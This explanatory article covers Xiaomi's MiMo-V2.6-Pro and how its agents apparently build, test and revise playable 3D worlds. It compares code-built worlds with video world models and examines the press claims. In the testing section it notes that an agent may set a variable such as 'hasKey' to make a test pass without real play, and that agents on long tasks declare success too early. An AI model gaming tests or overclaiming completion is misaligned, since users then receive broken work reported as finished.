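# How Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro builds playable 3D worlds with several AI agents

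## The model, the release and the two main ways to make a playable world

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a large language model from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones, home appliances and electric cars. Xiaomi released it on 22 September 2026 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning*, 2026), along with a smaller and cheaper model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Franzen's launch report, *'Better than DeepSeek'* (2026), is dated 21 September because it was still that day in the United States. Xiaomi showed several abilities at the launch, including building playable 3D worlds, which are scenes that a person can move through and act on, with rules that respond to the player's input. The model can start from a text prompt, an image or a video. Xiaomi calls this ability "Vibe World" (Mehta, *Move over, Claude and ChatGPT*, 2026).

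### What kind of model it is

According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report by Xiaomi's LLM-Core team, the Pro model has 1.02 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It uses only 42 billion of them for each token, a small unit of input or output such as a piece of a word or a patch of an image. It can do this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, every token passes through one large sub-network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 384 experts in such a layer and uses 8 at a time. The smaller Flash model has 310 billion parameters, with 15 billion active per token, and uses 8 experts out of 256.

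This saves computation but not memory. The machine has to hold all 384 experts, since the model may use any of them for the next token. Xiaomi prepared the model during training to run at four bits per parameter, but even at that precision the weights would fill roughly half a terabyte. MiMo-V2.6-Pro is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, and the MIT licence lets people modify the model and use it commercially without paying Xiaomi. In practice, they need to own or rent a server to run it. Everyone else can pay for access through Xiaomi's programming interface, at $0.435 per million tokens of input and $0.87 per million tokens of output.

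MiMo-V2.6-Pro has a context window of 1 million tokens, which is the amount of material it can take into account at once. Long contexts require a lot of computation because each token normally has to be compared with all earlier ones. MiMo-V2.6-Pro reduces this work by limiting 60 of its 70 layers to the last 128 tokens, while the other 10 cover the whole context. The long window is useful for building a game because a coding agent can keep source code, screenshots and reference images together in a single session, as Dotson (2026) points out in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

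Xiaomi calls MiMo-V2.6-Pro omnimodal, meaning that it accepts text, images, audio and video. Separate encoders turn pictures and sound into representations that sit in the same sequence as the text, so the main network processes them all together. The model outputs only text, so it can take in a photograph of a castle but cannot generate an image of one directly. To produce a castle that a player can walk around, it has to write code for it.

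### A room with a door

Suppose someone asks for a room with a door that opens.

The program first needs a *scene*: a floor, four walls, a lamp, a slab for the door, and a camera where the player's eyes are. All of this is data, so the door might be a box 2 metres high and 90 centimetres wide, with a brown material, a position and an angle of 0 degrees.

*Rendering* means computing the picture on the screen from that data. For every frame, commonly 60 times a second, the program works out which surfaces the camera faces and how the lamp lights them.

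The door can't open until the program has *interaction logic*, the code that determines what happens when the player does something. Here it could be a single rule that turns the door from 0 to 90 degrees over one second if the player stands within 2 metres of it and presses E. A second rule would keep the player from walking through the door while it is shut. In a full game the interaction logic also covers shooting, scoring, winning and losing.

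A language model could write all this in one reply, and the result might work. An *agent* is a language model that instead works in a loop, calling a tool, receiving the result and continuing until the task is done. In this case it would write the file, run it, take a screenshot with the door open, and find half of the door sticking through the wall because the box turns around its centre instead of its hinged edge. It would then change a line and take another screenshot.

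The model runs this loop with the help of the software around it, the *harness*, which supplies the instructions, tools and memory, carries out each tool call and returns the result. A harness can also let one agent start others, called *subagents*, which each do one part of the job in their own context. One might shape the door and furniture while another writes the rules for the keys, and the agent that started them puts the parts together. This is more than a single room needs, but it can be useful for a town with shops, traffic and a quest.

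### Programs and predicted frames

The room is a program that runs in a browser or a game engine. Another method produces something that looks much the same to the player, and people call both results "worlds", so they are easy to confuse.

A bit of notation helps, and Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide it in *Mundo*, a paper that reappears below. Call the state of the world at moment *t* *S*ₜ: where the player is, what angle the door has. Call the player's action *a*ₜ. A program computes

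*S*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*S*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

and then, as a separate step, draws a picture of the new state. In a game, *f* is the interaction logic plus whatever physics the engine supplies.

The second way has no such separate state. A neural network predicts the next video frame directly from the recent frames and the player's input, and each new frame becomes part of the input for the one after it. Written in the same style, with *x* for a frame and *k* for how far back the network looks, the network draws

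*x*ₜ₊₁ from *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ₋ₖ, …, *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

A network of this kind produces only pixels in which a door appears to be open, with no door angle that anyone could read or set. Researchers call it a world model, or more exactly a video world model. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's Genie models. Google's *Ask a Techspert* gives the example of a ball on the floor that rolls when the player bumps into it, with no game engine running in the background.

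Genie 4, the newest version, became available to Google AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and to developers a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). It generates worlds with sound at 720p and 24 frames per second.

**Persistence.** If a player opens a door in the program and returns an hour later, its angle is still 90 degrees because nothing has changed that number. If the program writes its state to a file, the door will still be open next week. A frame predictor has to reconstruct the door from earlier frames whenever it comes back into view. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) puts that model's visual memory at about a minute and explains that small inaccuracies accumulate when a model generates a world frame by frame. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page still lists drifting details and objects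 among the new model's limitations. Genie 4 is more realistic than Genie 3, but so far it supports only around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026) that players cannot resume a Genie 4 session after it ends.

**Editability.** In a world built from code, a programmer can make the door open more slowly by changing one number, and everything else stays the same. Editing Genie 4's worlds is in a way easier, since the player can just type that it should start to snow. But the network has no exact value to change, and Google DeepMind warns that drift becomes more noticeable after several complex edits. Rules are even harder to edit than scenery or weather. Even a score counter is difficult, because it has to change during play and legible text often appears in Genie 4 only if the opening description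 contained it.

**Visual realism.** Frame predictors produce much more realistic images than programs do. Google DeepMind's sample prompts include a river of pink satin rippling over a meadow and a skier throwing up snow in front of an action camera. A program would need a cloth simulation for the first and a good deal of work on particles and light for the second, along with detailed models and materials for everything in view. A frame predictor learns to produce these effects from video. It can also generate events that nobody has programmed, whereas a lamp in a program breaks only if somebody has written code for it. However, Luo and colleagues point out that realistic video is not necessarily physically valid, because quantities such as mass and friction stay implicit in the network.

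**Running cost.** A program costs money to build but almost nothing to play, because it runs on the player's own computer. A frame predictor has to run for as long as somebody is playing. 凤凰网 gives Genie 4's price for developers as about $6.05 a minute, or around 0.4 cents for each of the minute's 1,440 frames. If a MiMo agent read 20 million tokens and wrote 1 million while building a game, it would cost about $9.60 at Xiaomi's list prices. That would buy a little over a minute and a half of Genie 4, whereas a thousand people could play the finished game with no further charge for the model. These token counts are only illustrative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. Genie 4 also takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press on a fast connection, and its controls begin to stutter when the network's round trip exceeds 150 milliseconds, whereas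 a game on the player's own computer has no round trip.

So the program is currently better for a game with rules, levels and a reason to come back, while the frame predictor is better for a short visit to a place that looks filmed.

### A hybrid: Mundo

The two approaches can also work together. Mundo, which Luo and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University, the company ACE Robotics and other institutions presented in November 2026, combines them in three parts, starting from a few images of a real place. First, an agent (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in most of the experiments) uses a 3D detector to propose boxes for the objects, then merges duplicates, removes false detections and adds objects the detector missed. It draws the boxes over the original images and corrects them until a separate reviewer agent accepts the result or the budget runs out. This produces a scene program that lists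 each object with its position, size, mass and friction. A physics engine then runs the program. Finally, a video model turns the simulation's crude, flat-coloured frames into realistic footage, using the original images as a guide to appearance.

The division of labour is sensible. Code tracks where things are, physics determines how they move, and the video model supplies the surfaces, which are tedious to write by hand. The agent's corrections also improved the results on a standard set of indoor scans. Luo and colleagues scored how well the boxes matched the real objects, counting any pair that overlapped by at least a quarter of their combined volume. Mundo scored 51.3 out of 100, against 41.0 for the best detector on its own. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿, in *大晓机器人联合南洋理工大学发布最新成果* (2026), reports that the team has reconstructed a hotel's laundry area and simulated a washing machine's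 door opening.

Mundo, however, is mainly for training and testing robots. Its scene program sets out forces and movements on a timeline, the physics engine executes them, and the video comes afterwards, so a user directs the world more than plays it.

### Where MiMo belongs, and how it got there

MiMo-V2.6-Pro builds worlds as programs. It outputs text, and in Franzen's summary of the demonstration, the agents construct scenes, implement interaction logic, inspect the rendered output and refine the result, which fits only the program approach. Like the room with the door, a Vibe World should therefore last, be editable by people and take little compute to run. It should also share the room's weakness, which is that every object and rule has to come from code or from a file that the code loads.

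When Xiaomi launched MiMo-V2-Pro in March 2026, its demonstrations already included a 3D tower defence game made from a single prompt, and the team named coordinated multi-agent systems among its next goals, according to The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice*. The V2.5 series followed a month later, according to KOCPC's *Xiaomi releases the MiMo-V2.5 series of large models* (2026). Xiaomi opened it for public testing on 23 April and then released the weights under the MIT licence. On 11 June Xiaomi released MiMo Code, a harness for programming work, which GMT8 Press covered in *Xiaomi announces the open sourcing of the AI programming assistant MiMo Code* (2026). In September it widely released its MiMo Desktop apps for Windows and macOS, alongside V2.6. The flagship's size hardly changed over these releases. Like V2.6-Pro, V2-Pro and V2.5-Pro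 each had a little over a trillion parameters, with 42 billion active. Size therefore doesn't explain any improvement in V2.6-Pro's ability to build worlds, and the likely explanations are its training and the software around it.

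## What Xiaomi showed and how the press reported it

According to Mehta, Xiaomi presented Vibe World as a demonstration of MiMo-V2.6's 3D spatial reasoning, its ability to work out where things are and how they fit together. Of the launch examples, only the games and game worlds can count as playable 3D worlds. In other examples, the model makes a 3D object in Blender, a free modelling program, or controls a robot arm.

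新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), a Chinese news outlet that covers AI, describes the examples most fully in *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026). The table lists Xinzhiyuan's examples next to Mehta's and adds the tower defence game that Xiaomi showed in March with an earlier model, MiMo-V2-Pro.

| Example | Kind | Input | What the user can do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Middle Eastern city | Game world | Not given | "Interactive", but the description covers only camera movement | 新智元 |
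| *Prince of Persia* clone | Game | A prompt | Not given | Mehta |
| Wireframe pickup truck | Blender model | Text or a reference image | View it as it rotates | 新智元 |
| Franka Panda arm | Robot control | Several camera feeds | Nothing to play | Mehta |
| Tower defence (March, MiMo-V2-Pro) | Game | One text prompt | Defend against waves of enemies | The Decoder |

### The city and the *Prince of Persia* clone

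新智元 illustrates the city with a short looping clip. Pyramids and minarets stand on the horizon. Sand-coloured houses, wooden scaffolding and roofs of different heights fill the foreground. The camera moves in and out.

新智元 calls this an interactive open world, a term for games that let the player roam a large area instead of going through levels, but the description includes no character, enemy, door or goal. The city is a playable 3D world in a modest sense if the player can walk around and the walls are solid, but it is closer to an animated film if the camera only follows a preset path.

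Just under the headline of the Android Authority article, Mehta writes that the model can produce a *Prince of Persia* clone in "a few minutes". *Prince of Persia* is a series of action games in which the hero runs, climbs and fights through palaces and cities. Mehta may well mean the same city, since the setting fits, but doesn't mention the game again.

A clone would be a much bigger achievement than a city that looks right, because it would also need working climbing and combat, which a clip of the skyline wouldn't show. When the player jumps at a wall, the program has to find an edge within reach, check that there is room to stand above it, play the climbing animation and leave the hero on top of the roof instead of inside it. This has to work on every roof in the city. Sword fights need opponents who can find their way through the same streets.

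The gameplay of the older tower defence game, in which the player places towers along a route to stop waves of enemies, is better documented than the city's. The Decoder's caption mentions several types of tower and explosion effects. Xiaomi's release page for MiMo-V2-Pro also includes what appears to be the prompt, which requires several stages of increasing difficulty, displays for score and health, and controls to pause, resume and restart. It also specifies Three.js or Babylon.js, two code libraries for drawing 3D graphics in a browser. Anyone who has the game can check it against these instructions, for example by pressing restart to see whether the score returns to zero. The descriptions of the city include no such list of rules.

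### Blender models and a robot arm

Blender runs Python scripts, so a model that outputs only text can make objects in it. 新智元 reports that MiMo-V2.6 can start from a written description or a reference image. The example is a pickup truck whose body, wheel spokes, chassis rails and cargo bed are all procedural geometry, meaning shapes that code generates. For a wheel with six spokes, a script might create one spoke and copy it around the hub every 60 degrees.

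The clip shows the truck as a wireframe, with only the edges of its shapes visible, while it rotates and changes colour. A wireframe shows reasonably well whether the parts meet where they should, which 新智元 says they do, but it shows less about paint, glass and other surfaces. The truck also has no interaction logic. A game could load it as an object, but somebody would still have to write code for steering, suspension and crashes.

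Mehta reports that the model can use several camera feeds to control a Franka Panda, a robot arm that many research laboratories use. This is almost the reverse of building a world. In the earlier notation, building a world means writing the function *f*, whereas controlling a robot means choosing the next action *a*ₜ in a world that already exists. Both tasks require judging positions and distances from flat pictures. A model controlling an arm does this with camera images, and an agent checking a game does it with a screenshot to decide which wall is in the wrong place.

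It isn't clear whether the arm was physical or simulated. Dotson lists "embodied simulation" among Xiaomi's demonstrations, which probably refers to the same example. "Embodied" is the usual word for AI that acts through a body. If the arm was simulated, the task was easier in some respects, because a simulated arm can drop a cup repeatedly and start again.

Xiaomi also showed the model making music, which it must do by writing notation or code for another program to play. A game's soundtrack would have to be made the same way or come from an existing file.

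### What the reporters checked

Mehta, Dotson and 新智元 don't describe playing any of the games or asking the model to build one, and Franzen presents the 3D worlds as a demonstration by Xiaomi. This is normal for launch coverage. Mehta's article, for example, came out on the day of the release, too soon to have tested a game properly. The articles therefore all draw on the same evidence, and their agreement adds little to it.

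In a single sentence, Dotson lists game worlds, Blender modelling, embodied simulation and workflows that combine video and music, and attributes all of them to Xiaomi's announcement.

Mehta also attributes most claims to Xiaomi but gives no source for the "few minutes". The body of the article gives no duration, and Mehta doesn't say whether the time was measured from the first prompt or from the last of several attempts. Xiaomi also offers a faster variant, MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed, which produces text up to 20 times as fast as the standard model according to Dotson and Franzen, and up to 10 times as fast according to 新智元. If the few minutes were measured with UltraSpeed, the standard model could take far longer.

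新智元 makes the most specific claims about quality, including that the city's frame rate stays stable as the camera moves, with no obvious dropped frames and no objects passing through each other. The article's evidence is an animated GIF 550 pixels wide. GIFs usually have a much lower frame rate than games, and converting a recording to GIF normally discards many frames, so a stutter lasting a thirtieth of a second could easily be missing from it.

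新智元 doesn't name the computer that ran the city, either. The computer matters because a workstation with an expensive graphics card can draw even a badly built city smoothly, while a phone may struggle with a well-built one. A useful test would measure the frame rate on a named computer during a walk down the most crowded street.

新智元 also credits the model with planning the structure of the scene and reusing its assets, which are ready-made pieces such as 3D models and textures. In a city, a program that stores one house and draws it 500 times in different places needs much less memory than one that stores 500 separate houses, and the graphics card can draw the copies together. MiMo may have done this, but 新智元 quotes none of the code needed to check.

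The praise for a consistent style is better supported because readers can judge it for themselves, though only from a short clip. 新智元 finds that the colours and buildings fit together across the whole city and don't look like a collage. But players spend most of their time at street level, where they would notice a missing back wall or the same doorway on every house.

新智元 concludes from the truck that MiMo now matches the leading closed models in spatial reasoning and control of detail, but the article shows no truck by another model for comparison. Giving two or three models the same prompt would have been a simple way to support the claim.

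According to 新智元, the model finishes each round quickly enough for users to fit in more revisions. The article gives no timings, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis lists the standard version as slower than average on its page *MiMo-V2.6-Pro*.

### Whether several agents built the worlds

In a summary, Franzen credits MiMo with "coordinating multiple agents to create playable 3D worlds". Mehta, Dotson and 新智元 describe the 3D examples but don't mention agents working together. The press reports therefore give less support for the coordination between agents, the most distinctive part of the story, than for the existence of the worlds.

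Two sources still give reason to believe the claim. On 20 October, IT之家's *小米 MiMo-V2.6-Pro 正式上线 WorkBuddy，支持 1M 超长上下文多智能体分工协作等* (2026) reported that the model was available on WorkBuddy, an AI assistant for the workplace. The article lists dividing work among several agents as one of the model's abilities, but only in general terms and without mentioning games. Xiaomi's technical report, *MiMo-V2.6*, describes training software that tracks subagents and several agent roles within a single attempt at a task, so the model's training at least included this way of working.

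A clip can't show whether several agents built the city, because it would look the same if one agent had built it alone. "Multiple agents" could also mean different things. Ten agents might each build a district at the same time, which would mainly save time. Or one agent might write everything while another checks screenshots and reports problems, which would mainly catch mistakes. Franzen mentions inspection and refinement in the summary but doesn't specify which agent does what, which a log of the session would show.

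### What a hands-on account can add

The developer Simon Willison published such a record for a different model. He had Claude Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, build a 3D browser game in the coding tool Claude Code, then shared the session and exported a transcript. The transcript shows that the model made an index page, added a copy of Three.js, wrote a script that generates textures and looked over some of the results. It then built a basic version of the game and began testing it in a browser with Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate web pages.

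Willison also noticed that a metal texture the model had made for a trash can didn't seem to sit quite right in the finished game, a flaw that a promotional clip would probably have left out.

Developers can do the same with MiMo. As of early December 2026, however, most of the public evidence for Vibe World seems to come from Xiaomi's own demonstrations. 新智元 cites votes from Design Arena, a site where people compare the work of different models, but gives no separate result for 3D worlds.

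### What a selected demonstration can establish

If 新智元's description of the city is accurate, MiMo-V2.6 and the software around it have produced such a city at least once, perhaps with human help. That would be evidence that an open-weight model can do it, but it would not show how often other people could get the same result.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability *p* of producing something good enough to show, and that the company makes *n* independent attempts. The probability of getting at least one good result is

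1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that succeeds only one time in ten has an 88% chance of producing at least one good demonstration if the company tries 20 times. That is close to the 90% chance that a model that succeeds nine times in ten has on its first attempt. The viewer sees one good city in both cases, but a developer using the less reliable model would find that it fails on nine requests out of ten.

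Xiaomi also chose which part of each result to show. Many faults in games appear only after some time or in unusual places. For example, the player may fall through a roof, an enemy may get stuck behind a cart, or a quest may stall because its last character never appears. A clip of a few seconds can leave out all such faults, even when someone playing for half an hour would likely run into some of them.

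Estimating *p* from 20 builds of the same prompt would cost only about $190, since one build costs about $9.60 with the illustrative token counts from the previous section. Most of the work would be playing the 20 games and deciding, by rules set in advance, which count as successes.

### Missing details

Xiaomi has been unusually open about other parts of the project. Besides the weights, it released more than 7,000 training environments, its training framework and a running log of the training. It has been much less forthcoming about the 3D worlds. The technical report's sections on visual tasks and results don't cover how Xiaomi made the demonstrations. If the launch post does, then Mehta, Dotson and 新智元 don't pass the details on:

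- The prompts for the city, the truck and the game. A good city from one sentence would be far more impressive than the same city from a ten-page design with reference pictures. It would also help to know whether the agents made the houses themselves or loaded them from an existing library.
- How many agents worked on each world, and what each one did.
- How many rounds of building and checking they needed. Xiaomi has given a figure of this kind before. On its page for the previous flagship, Xiaomi wrote that MiMo-V2.5-Pro could keep going for more than a thousand tool calls with a suitable harness.
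- How long the work took, apart from Mehta's unsourced "few minutes". 新智元 is more precise about a scientific demonstration in the same article, the design of a material that captures pollutants from water. There it reports that a month's work shrank to two or three days, and it quotes a named researcher at Peking University who assessed the result.
- The cost of each world. The price per token is public, but the number of tokens is not. Artificial Analysis puts the average cost of a task in its own index at $0.13, but none of the index's ten parts is specifically about building 3D games.
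- How many attempts Xiaomi discarded, and whether a person corrected the ones that it kept.
- The source code. At launch, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, contained the Pro and Flash models and a small model with 9 billion parameters, but no games. This isn't conclusive, since a developer would more likely put a game somewhere else.

A link to a playable version would fill several of these gaps. Anyone could explore the streets and measure the frame rate on their own machine. If the city runs in a browser, each visitor's computer has to download the program, so anyone could also check the code to see whether the houses are copies of each other.

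## How several agents build, check and revise a world

MiMo-V2.6-Pro outputs only text, so other software has to run the code or files it writes before a world appears on the screen. Xiaomi has not published a log of such a build, so the best outline is Franzen's summary, in which several agents write the scene and its rules, inspect the result and refine it.

Two Xiaomi documents help explain the rest, though applying them to a 3D game takes some inference. *MiMo Code*, a technical post about the company's programming harness, explains how the harness starts subagents and checks whether the work is finished. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how the training software handled subagents and screenshots.

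Suppose someone uploads a photo of a lighthouse and asks for a game on a small island. The player has to find a key on the beach, unlock the lighthouse, climb the stairs and light the lamp before dark. A build might go like this:

| Step | In the lighthouse game | Documented by Xiaomi or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Take in the text and the photo | Documented |
| Plan | Fix the layout, the units and the list of files | Inferred, though Xiaomi documents planning for other work |
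| Divide the work | Give the island, the tower and the rules to different agents | Several agents: documented. Who does what: inferred |
| Write scene code | Create the beach, tower, stairs, lamp and key | Documented |
| Write interaction logic | Program the key, the door, climbing and nightfall | Documented |
| Run and render | Open the game, probably in a browser | Inferred, but inspection requires it |
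| Take screenshots | Capture the tower from several sides | Inspection: documented. Screenshots: inferred from training |
| Compare with the request | Notice that the photo's red bands are missing | Inferred |
| Repair and repeat | Add the bands and run the game again | Documented |
| Stop | Confirm that a player can light the lamp | Inferred, though MiMo Code has such a check |

### From a photo to a plan

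The photo shows the lighthouse's colours, windows and proportions, but not its back or interior. It doesn't directly show the size either, because a small tower close to the camera can look like a large one further away. The door gives a sense of scale. If it is about 2 metres high and the tower looks six times as tall, the tower is about 12 metres tall. A video that circles the building would settle more of these questions.

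Where the photo doesn't show a detail, an agent has to guess, and all the agents have to use the same guess. The plan might therefore specify that one unit is one metre, the y axis points up, the foot of the tower is at the origin and the door faces south. It might also list the facts the game has to store, such as `hasKey`, `doorOpen` and `lampLit`, and which agent writes which file.

Xiaomi used a similar arrangement to make practice environments for office work, according to *MiMo-V2.6*. A planning agent laid out the workspace, chose the software tools and decided what the files and databases should contain. Several agents then produced the contents in parallel from that plan. A review agent checked that names, figures, dates and references agreed across the environment, and the workflow repaired any inconsistencies. A game made by several agents needs the same kind of consistency, although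 these environments consisted of documents and databases.

Xiaomi's *MiMo Code Released and Open-Sourced* also describes MiMo Code's Compose mode, which takes a simple idea through design, planning, coding, testing and review. Xiaomi gave MiMo Code and Anthropic's Claude Code the same instruction, to write a version of Redis, a widely used database. It reports that MiMo Code spent longer planning but finished sooner, with much more complete tests. This is a single example, and Xiaomi gives no timings.

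### Dividing the work

According to the README for Xiaomi's *MiMo Code*, the main agent can create subagents whenever it needs them. These subagents share the current session's context and can work in parallel or in the background.

For larger jobs, the main agent can write a short JavaScript program that starts the subagents. In the lighthouse game, the program could start one agent on the island, one on the tower and one on the rules, wait for all three to finish, and then start a fourth to join the parts. The program enforces this order. Xiaomi found that having the main agent follow written instructions instead fails in complex workflows, because the model may skip a stage or lose part of the instructions when the harness compresses a long conversation. The harness also saves each result to disk, so an interrupted build can continue from where it stopped.

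The training software had to record work of this kind, and *MiMo-V2.6* explains how it organised the data in four levels:

- A *sample* is one prompt, such as the request for the lighthouse game.
- A *sequence* is one complete attempt at it, which the key terms of reinforcement learning call a rollout.
- A *context* is one branch of dialogue within the attempt. The island agent and the tower agent would each have their own.
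- A *segment* is a single turn in a branch: an instruction, a piece of the model's output or the result of a tool call.

Several contexts can be active at once. When a new request arrives, the software finds the branch that the request continues and processes only the added text. The island agent's fifty attempts at a convincing rock therefore don't have to appear in the rule-writing agent's conversation. This helps because models follow instructions less reliably as their input grows, which Xiaomi gives as one reason for MiMo Code's design.

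The more obvious gain is time. If the island takes 20 minutes, the tower 30 and the rules 25, one agent needs 75 minutes. With three agents the time is

*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃) + *t*ⱼₒᵢₙ,

where the last term is the time for joining the parts. If that takes 15 minutes, the whole build takes 45. Three agents have saved 30 minutes, well short of two-thirds of the time, and adding a fourth to paint the seagulls wouldn't make the tower any faster.

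MiMo Code can also use parallel work to choose a better next step. In its experimental Max Mode, the model produces five candidate plans at each turn, then picks one to carry out. Xiaomi reports a 10–20% improvement on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, using about four to five times as many tokens. MiMo Code doesn't execute the plans before choosing, so when the model plans a staircase in a 3D scene, it can't compare how the five versions would look.

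### Scene code and rules

For the staircase, suppose the lamp room is 10 metres above the ground and each step is 20 centimetres high. The tower agent needs 50 steps, and it can place all of them with one short loop. If each step turns by 18 degrees and *r* is the distance from the tower's centre, step *i* goes to

(*r* cos 18*i*°, 0.2*i*, *r* sin 18*i*°).

The stairs make two and a half turns. They rise 4 metres in one full turn, which leaves enough headroom. The agent can check all this with arithmetic before anything appears on the screen.

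Meanwhile, the rules agent writes how the player walks and what happens when the player touches the key, presses a button at the door or reaches the lamp. Many games let a character step automatically over obstacles up to a set height and treat taller ones as walls. If the rules agent sets that height at 15 centimetres and the stairs are taller, the player gets stuck at the first stair and can't finish the game, even though the staircase and the walking code each work on their own.

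### Where the parts meet

Agents can just as easily mismatch their units or axes. If the island agent works in metres and the tower agent in centimetres, the tower's 2-metre door becomes 200 metres high on the island. Blender treats the z axis as up, while Three.js normally uses y, so a tower moved from one to the other without conversion lies on its side.

Mismatched names cause faults that are harder to notice. One agent might store the key as `hasKey` while another checks for `keyFound`. In JavaScript, reading a property that doesn't exist normally returns `undefined` without an error message. That value counts as false in a test, so the door stays locked.

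Shared state can cause errors both in the game and during the build. In the game, the door's code and the saving code might keep separate records of whether the door is open. If those records disagree after a saved game is loaded, the player could walk through a door that looks shut. During the build, two agents might open the same file, make different changes and save it one after the other, so the second save overwrites the first agent's work.

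MiMo Code prevents the latter problem in its own memory files by allowing only one agent or process to write to each file. A game build could apply the same rule to source files. Only the rules agent would change the list of shared facts, and the other agents would send it requests. This would slow the work a little, but it would be much easier than finding out why a door sometimes fails to open for a player who has the key.

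Testing each part alone won't catch most of these faults, because each part works as its agent intended. The main agent or a separate reviewer has to run the whole game.

### What a screenshot costs

MiMo's training included visual feedback. *MiMo-V2.6* mentions agents that repeatedly take screenshots and accumulate gigabytes of image data in a single attempt. That amount is plausible, since an uncompressed 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot is about 6 megabytes and 200 of them take up about 1.2 gigabytes.

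The model receives far less than this in tokens. Its visual encoder divides a picture into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and merges them in blocks of two by two, so each token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. As an illustrative calculation, a 1920 by 1080 screenshot needs 60 squares across and 34 down, with the last row partly empty:

60 × 34 = 2,040 tokens.

Two hundred screenshots therefore take about 408,000 tokens, or roughly two-fifths of the 1-million-token context window, but cost only about 18 cents in total at the full input price. Saving context space is a much better reason than saving money for an agent to limit its screenshots.

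Halving a screenshot's width and height reduces it to about 510 tokens. The agent can still see whether the tower stands upright, but it may miss a thin gap between the wall and the roof. It could sensibly use small screenshots for the overall layout and full-size ones for details.

To save work during training, Xiaomi's software sent only new images with each request. The model's cache already held the calculations for earlier images, as long as it remained valid.

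### What a screenshot misses

A picture of the lighthouse from the beach shows only the side that faces the camera. The agent has to look from behind, from inside and from the top as well. Even a complete set of still images leaves out most of the game:

| Fault | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| The tower lies on its side | One screenshot |
| The red bands are missing | One screenshot beside the photo |
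| The key floats above the sand | A screenshot from a low angle |
| The tower has no back wall | A screenshot from behind |
| The player can't get up the first stair | Walking into it |
| The key doesn't open the door | Picking it up and trying the door |
| The lamp stays lit after a restart | Finishing the game and starting again |
| The picture stutters on the beach | Measuring the time between frames |

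An agent can play part of the game with a script. The script presses the forward key for five seconds and then reads the player's height from the program. If the player is still at the foot of the stairs, at height zero, the agent has found the fault without using any image tokens.

Scripted tests can also miss faults. To test the door quickly, an agent might set `hasKey` to true instead of walking to the beach and picking up the key. The door opens and the test passes, even if the key is buried under the sand where no player can reach it. In at least one test, the agent has to play the game from start to finish using only the controls a person would have.

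Movement can be hard to judge from separate pictures, so MiMo's ability to take video could help. Because its encoder combines two video frames in each patch, a ten-second recording sampled at two frames per second would need about 20,400 tokens at full size, as many as ten screenshots. That sampling rate may be enough to show the door swinging the wrong way, but not a brief stutter.

A successful test run doesn't show how hard a game is for a new player. A script that knows where the key is might light the lamp in 70 seconds, while a new player might spend three minutes looking behind rocks. If night falls after two minutes, the game can be won, but most people will lose their first attempt. The designer may want the game to be that hard, but an agent can't tell from the test run.

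### Repairs and the decision to stop

Every repair can break something that already worked. For example, if an agent raises the step limit from 15 to 60 centimetres to be safe, the player can climb the stairs but can also step over the garden wall and reach the key without solving anything.

Xiaomi documented a similar setback when MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The first version that compiled passed 137 of 233 tests. In the 512th round, reorganising the code made two tests fail again. The model diagnosed and fixed the problem, and the finished compiler passed all 233 tests after 672 tool calls and 4.3 hours.

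A compiler is easy to check because its output is either correct or not, and the Peking University course that the task came from supplied the tests. The lighthouse game has no tests unless an agent writes them. The agents should then repeat all the earlier tests after each repair, because a fault that appears in round 512 may be in a part of the island that nobody has visited since round 40.

Xiaomi observed that agents on long tasks tend to declare success too early, and MiMo Code has a feature called Goal to prevent this. The user writes a stopping condition in ordinary language. When the agent tries to finish, the harness starts a separate model call that reads the whole conversation, including the tool results, and checks whether the condition is met. If it isn't, the agent receives a description of what is missing and continues working. The separate call can also find that the task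 is impossible.

Xiaomi says the judge blocks finished work more often than it approves unfinished work, and that these mistaken blocks happen mainly when problems in the surrounding software make tests fail. Endless loops occur in less than 0.5% of cases, and the harness has a limit that ends them.

The judge takes no part in the work, but it reads the same record as the agent and, as Xiaomi describes it, doesn't play the game itself. If no agent climbed the stairs, the record won't show a fault there. "The lighthouse game is finished" is therefore a poor stopping condition. A better one would require a recorded run in which a script starts on the beach and lights the lamp using only the player's controls, followed by a restart that returns everything to its starting state.

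### Remembering a long build

Code, error messages and screenshots can eventually fill even a million-token context, so MiMo Code saves the state of the work at about 20%, 45% and 70% of the context budget. While the main agent keeps working, a separate subagent reads the conversation and fills in a file with 11 fixed fields, including the next action, the files involved, past errors and design decisions. Near the limit, the harness opens a fresh context and gives the agent up to about 65,000 tokens from the saved files.

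If the budget is the full million, 98 large screenshots are enough to reach the first of these points. The saved file is text, so after a fresh start the agent may have only a sentence such as "the south wall has a gap below the window" in place of the picture. It can take a new screenshot, but a decision like "one unit is one metre" has to be in the notes. Otherwise, the agent may later add a door to the lighthouse at the wrong scale.

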